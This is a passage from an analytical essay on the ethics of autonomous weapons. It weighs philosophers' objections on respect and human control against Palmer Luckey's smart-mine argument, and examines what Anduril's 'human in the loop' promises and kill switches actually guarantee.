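Sparrow's other objection starts from the American philosopher Thomas Nagel, who argued that people must treat one another as persons in anything they intentionally do to each other, even in war. A soldier can do this while killing, by attacking people because they are combatants and sparing those who are not. Sparrow says this relationship between attacker and victim seems to be missing when a machine selects the victim, because in a sense nobody has decided whether that person should live or die.

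Sparrow then identified a weakness in his own objection. If the machine is only a tool, the relationship is between the victims and the officer who sent it. That officer doesn't know who the victims will be, but neither does an officer who fires a cruise missile at coordinates 1,000 kilometers away, or a soldier who lays a mine.

Sparrow therefore falls back on a more modest claim, that respect depends partly on convention. Armies forbid mutilating dead enemies because it expresses contempt, even though it causes no pain. He cites a survey that found widespread hostility to letting robots kill people, and takes it as evidence that most people think such killing treats human beings "like vermin." He admits that this case is weaker than critics would like, but thinks it is strong enough to support a ban.

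A reply in the same journal, also called *Robots and Respect* (2016), argued that the difference Sparrow saw between autonomous weapons and accepted ones was an illusion. Sparrow's modest version is also weak because it depends on conventions, which change. If Luckey persuaded most people that a smart mine was the humane choice, laying one would no longer express contempt, and the objection would lose most of its force.

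Peter Asaro, the philosopher who asked about Anduril's error rates, bases his objection on human rights rather than public opinion. *On banning autonomous weapon systems* (Asaro, 2012) argues that the human rights to life and due process create a duty not to let a machine start using lethal force by itself. A person must first determine that the force is legitimate, "in each and every case." Greater accuracy can't satisfy this duty. If a court replaced its judges with software that convicted fewer innocent people, the defendants would still have lost their chance to be heard by a person.

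Taken literally, Asaro's duty rules out both the pressure-plate mine and the smart mine, because nobody considers the particular crew about to die in either case. It would allow a soldier to fire a mine while looking through an excellent camera. Asaro wants governments to spend their research money on technology like the camera, which helps people make better decisions.

### Heller's answer, and a mine from the Cold War

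Heller thinks critics compare machines with an ideal soldier who doesn't exist. Soldiers in a firefight rarely have time to reflect on the value of a life, and a bomber crew at 25,000 feet can't see anybody's face. The victim of a long-range strike can't tell whether a person or a machine selected the target. Heller also denies that autonomous weapons "decide" anything, because they carry out targeting rules people gave them.

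One of Heller's examples closely fits Luckey's argument. During the Cold War, the US Navy used a deep-water mine called CAPTOR that could tell friendly submarines from enemy ones by their sound. It fired a torpedo at any Soviet submarine that came within range. This was decades before Luckey asked for a mine that could tell its targets apart, and Heller says weapons like CAPTOR drew no significant ethical objection.

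Elke Schwarz, a political theorist, and Neil Renic, who studies the ethics of war, disagree with Heller. In *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* (2025), they argue that critics object to giving a machine a role that used to require human judgment. That objection doesn't depend on believing that the machine decides as a person does. A soldier who fires into a wood without knowing who is there still understands what it means to kill someone, whereas a machine never does. In an earlier article, *Crimes of Dispassion* (2023), they argued that autonomous weapons also dehumanize the people who use them, because official approval and routine wear down their restraint.

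Their example of such routine is the Pentagon's Maven system. They cite a report that a user could approve as many as 80 targets in an hour, or one every 45 seconds. At that pace, a person may exercise little judgment even when approving every target, so the example counts against some forms of human control as well as against autonomy.

Schwarz and Renic also reject the assumption that the weapon will be accurate. They call the belief that machines will morally outperform soldiers "an article of faith," and they are right that some of Heller's evidence is poor. He cites a company's figure of 94.78% accuracy at sorting pictures of consumer goods, and a promotional video for a scanner that looks for hidden weapons in places such as shopping malls. Poor evidence is a reason to doubt that an accurate weapon will exist, but it doesn't show that using one would be wrong.

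They say CAPTOR isn't comparable to the weapons that worry critics most, which will use AI to look for a much broader range of targets. This is a fair answer to Heller, who writes about autonomous weapons in general. But it barely weakens Luckey's example, because a mine that looks only for tanks is more like CAPTOR than Maven.

Heller shows that the alleged disrespect is not new, but not that it is acceptable. Someone could conclude that high-altitude bombing and mines are also disrespectful, and Sparrow notes that the comparison may make people more uneasy about those older weapons. Heller admits that he can't refute anyone who thinks avoiding dehumanization matters more than avoiding mistaken deaths. But anyone who holds that view must either be willing to tell the families on the bus that the less accurate mine was the better choice or oppose both mines.

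### A tank has people in it

A mine aimed at tanks still kills people, because a T-72 has a crew of three. The mine can't consider their lives any more than a pressure plate can, so Asaro's objection applies to it in full.

The objection about respect is more serious when a weapon targets people, because it has to reduce a human being to a pattern of heat, shape and movement. Stop Killer Robots' *Targeting people and digital dehumanisation* gives this as a reason for the ban the coalition wants. An anti-tank mine's target profile, by contrast, describes a machine, and the crew are in danger only while inside it.

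A person can also stop being a lawful target without looking much different. It is illegal to attack someone who has surrendered or is too badly wounded to fight. Sparrow points out that a computer may be unable to tell an unconscious soldier from one lying in ambush. A mine that recognized soldiers perfectly by their uniforms and rifles would kill both.

The case against such weapons is even stronger in policing than in war, because police may generally kill only to protect someone from a serious threat, while soldiers may kill enemy soldiers who pose no immediate danger. Christof Heyns, a former UN expert on unlawful killings, called the use of force by unmanned systems in law enforcement an "affront to human dignity," as quoted in a post on the ICRC's law and policy blog.

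Tanks avoid most of these difficulties, but not all. A crew might be driving toward enemy lines to surrender. Peacekeepers have tanks too, and Sparrow mentions old ones that children climb on in playgrounds. Russia and Ukraine both use the T-72, so a mine that recognizes the model perfectly could still destroy a tank on its own side. A pressure plate has the same faults. Sparrow agrees that machines may become better than people at telling tanks from civilian vehicles within a defined area.

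Sparrow also wrote that if people think of autonomous weapons as nothing more than sophisticated land mines, it may be "hard to see what all the fuss is about." He thinks the difficult cases are weapons too complex for that comparison. Luckey's example is among the easiest to defend, and a good answer about the mine doesn't tell us what he would say about a drone that hunts infantry.

### What does Anduril mean by "human in the loop"?

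When Luckey discusses particular weapons, he often appeals to human responsibility. In Sydney, according to Scott-Stevenson, he promised that Anduril's software would make no life-or-death decision without a person "directly responsible for that happening." In 2023, Trae Stephens, another co-founder, similarly promised an "accountable, responsible party in the loop" for all decisions that could involve killing.

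After the Pepperdine talk in October 2024, TechCrunch asked Anduril to explain Luckey's remark about the mine. Slashdot's *Silicon Valley Is Debating If AI Weapons Should Be Allowed To Decide* reproduces part of the resulting article. Shannon Prior, a company spokesperson, said Luckey was only concerned about "bad people using bad AI" and had not meant that robots should be programmed to kill people on their own. Prior also denied that Luckey and Stephens disagreed, saying Stephens had meant only that someone should be accountable, not that a human should always make the call.

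Seven months later, CBS News reported that Anduril's products can use AI to identify, select and eliminate a target, and added, "No operator is required." It also mentioned the kill switch. "Human in the loop" could mean that a person chooses each target, that a person can stop the weapon, or that a person is responsible for what it does. The four statements differ on these points.

| Statement | Does a person choose each target? | Can a person stop the weapon? | Does a person answer for it? |
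|---|---|---|---|
| Luckey in Sydney, 2022 | Most listeners would think so | Not mentioned | Yes |
| Stephens, 2023 | Most listeners would think so | Not mentioned | Yes |
| Prior, 2024 | Not always | Not mentioned | Yes |
| CBS on Anduril's products, 2025 | Not necessarily | Yes, with the kill switch | Not mentioned |

The statements are consistent if the company promises only that somebody will be accountable, which is the weaker reading of Luckey's words in Sydney. CBS was describing what the products can do, and an army may still assign an operator to a weapon that doesn't need one. But the officer who ordered soldiers to lay a TM-62M is also accountable for it, so by this standard the dumb mine has a human in the loop too.

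Prior's account of Luckey's remark is harder to accept. Luckey's question at Pepperdine was about a mine too crude to recognize a bus, not about bad people with bad AI, and he asked it to rebut the rule that a robot should never decide who lives and who dies. Prior might have meant that Anduril would let a weapon attack tanks by itself but not individual people, which would be an important limit. But Luckey made no such distinction 14 months later on Fox, when he mocked countries for boasting that they keep robots out of life-and-death decisions. Thubron understood him to mean that AI should be allowed to make them.

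### What can a kill switch do?

A kill switch works only if somebody notices that the weapon is about to make a mistake, has time to react and can get a signal through. The first two conditions are often harder to meet than the third. A mine that misidentifies a bus may fire a second later, before the soldier with the switch can notice the mistake. The switch is more useful against a fault that lasts, such as a drone that keeps flying toward the wrong town.

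Some weapons are out of contact on purpose. Sparrow notes that submarines have to avoid communicating before and during combat so that the enemy doesn't find them. If Anduril's submarine spends weeks listening for ships, its kill switch won't work until it can receive a message. The people who send it have to control it beforehand by limiting its area, its targets and the length of its mission.

Someone also has to decide whether the weapon may fire when nobody can communicate with it. If it has to hold its fire, it won't attack a fishing boat it has misidentified, but it could also let an enemy destroyer escape. Anduril doesn't seem to have said publicly which rule its weapons follow.

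Some engineers have suggested that a weapon could contact a person whenever it is unsure. Sparrow objects that this would sacrifice the speed and independence that make autonomy useful. He also argues that if people can't trust a machine's moral judgment, they can't trust it to detect when that judgment is unreliable. The radar network that misidentified unfamiliar vehicles with high confidence had a similar fault. A mine connected by wire avoids the loss of speed and independence, but people still couldn't trust it to detect when its judgment is unreliable.

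A kill switch can also lead people to blame the wrong person. If an operator had two seconds to act and no clear understanding of the situation, it would be unfair to blame them for not pressing the button, and doing so would help everyone who designed and approved the weapon avoid responsibility.

### Who should set the limits?

Luckey's answer is the government. In early 2026 the AI company Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its systems for mass surveillance or for fully autonomous weapons without human oversight. Angelo (2026) reported in *Palmer Luckey says Silicon Valley has the Pentagon all wrong* that the Pentagon then labeled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk," a term it usually reserves for companies from hostile countries. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said the company could not "in good conscience" agree to the Pentagon's request. As of 6 March, Anthropic planned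 to challenge the label in court and was still talking to the Pentagon.

Luckey told the *New York Post* that such decisions should stay "in the hands of the people." He said that anyone who wants defense companies to restrict whom they work with beyond what the law requires is choosing a "corporatocracy" over democracy. He added that he would sell to anyone the US government allowed him to.

He has a point about power. Voters can remove a president but not the head of a software company. If a government depends on one supplier, that supplier could gain a veto over its policy. Angelo writes that Anthropic's partnership with the Pentagon had once been exclusive.

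But Anthropic refused to supply its product for two purposes, which is different from deciding what the government may do. By early March the Pentagon had agreements with OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, so the refusal had not stopped it from getting AI elsewhere. A law can allow a weapon without requiring any particular company to build it. Luckey's charge would be fairer if Anthropic had been the only possible supplier, or had secretly disabled its software after selling it.

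His position also fits awkwardly with his argument in Sydney that principled people should build autonomous weapons because less principled people would otherwise do it. If a company should leave every decision about use to the government, its principles can affect only how well it designs and tests the weapons and how honestly it describes them. Those things matter a great deal, but his audience of engineers might have expected their principles to have more influence.

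To set the limits, the public needs clear answers to the questions that Current Affairs quotes from Luckey about what counts as an offensive weapon and what counts as having no human in the loop. Weapons makers know better than most voters what their products can do. The parents of the children on the bus are also unlikely to be American voters, so democratic control in Washington would probably give them no say.

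Companies already influence the governments that Luckey wants to leave in charge. By October 2024, Anduril and the software company Palantir had together spent more than $4 million on lobbying that year, according to Slashdot's extract. Joe Lonsdale, who co-founded Palantir and invested in Anduril, said companies don't want to make policy, but he also said the industry should "teach Congress" about AI. Luckey is now helping to lead the Pentagon's study of AI weapons. Lobbying and advising are legal, and officials need technical advice, but this influence makes it harder to separate the people's decision from the companies'.

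### Does it matter that Luckey sells weapons?

Luckey profits if governments accept his argument, because his company, Anduril, sells autonomous weapons. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) reports that Anduril published a 7,000-word document calling for changes in how the Pentagon buys technology. In the Pepperdine talk where he made the land mine remark, Luckey called himself a propagandist and said, according to Gizmodo, that he would "put forward only my version" if that would persuade people.

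Neither fact shows that his argument is wrong, because other people can check his reasons without trusting him. Sauer, for example, reached much the same conclusion about anti-tank mines, and anyone can compare the weight of a bus with the trigger weight of a TM-62M.

His interest matters more where the public has to rely on his company's word. That includes the claim that every Anduril product has a kill switch, and any claim about how rarely its weapons misidentify a target. Schwarz and Renic say industry claims deserve at least as much scrutiny as Heller gives to human soldiers.

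Luckey's propagandist remark is also a reason to consider what he may leave out. He says he will present only his own version, so he may say nothing false and still not mention that a soldier could watch the road and fire the mine by wire.
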